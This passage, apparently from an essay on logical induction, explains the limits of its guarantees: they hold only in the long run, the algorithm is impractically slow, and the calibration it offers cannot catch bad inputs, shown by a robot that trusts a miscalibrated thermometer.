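These guarantees hold only in the long run, and there is no general limit on how long that may be. A logical inductor remains one even if someone replaces its prices on the first million days with arbitrary ones, so it could price 0 = 1 at 99 cents for that whole period. The agent also has no general way to tell whether its prices have become trustworthy. The theorems would therefore give a robot with a ten-year battery life no assurance about any particular belief.

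The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It uses computing power inefficiently and cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm still shows that calibration and a form of self-trust are possible for a computable reasoner, which the theorems of Löb and Oakes might have given reason to doubt.

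A faster algorithm would still depend on its inputs. The inductor learns to predict what the deductive process will publish, and the proofs assume that everything published follows from the axioms. If a flipped bit adds "91 is prime" to the list of theorems, shares in that statement pay out, and traders will push its price towards $1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about agents that rely on proof. These agents can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but their conclusions about the world depend on assumptions about observations and memory, so those conclusions are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

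Because of the same gap, the robot can be well calibrated against its thermometer and still be wrong about the room. Suppose the thermometer reads two degrees high. Every day the robot forecasts whether the temperature will exceed 22 degrees, then uses the thermometer to check the outcome. Over many years, the readings exceed 22 on 70% of the days to which it assigned a 70% chance, and a thorough audit of its records finds no bias. But the robot has recorded the wrong outcome on every day when the room was between 20 and 22 degrees.
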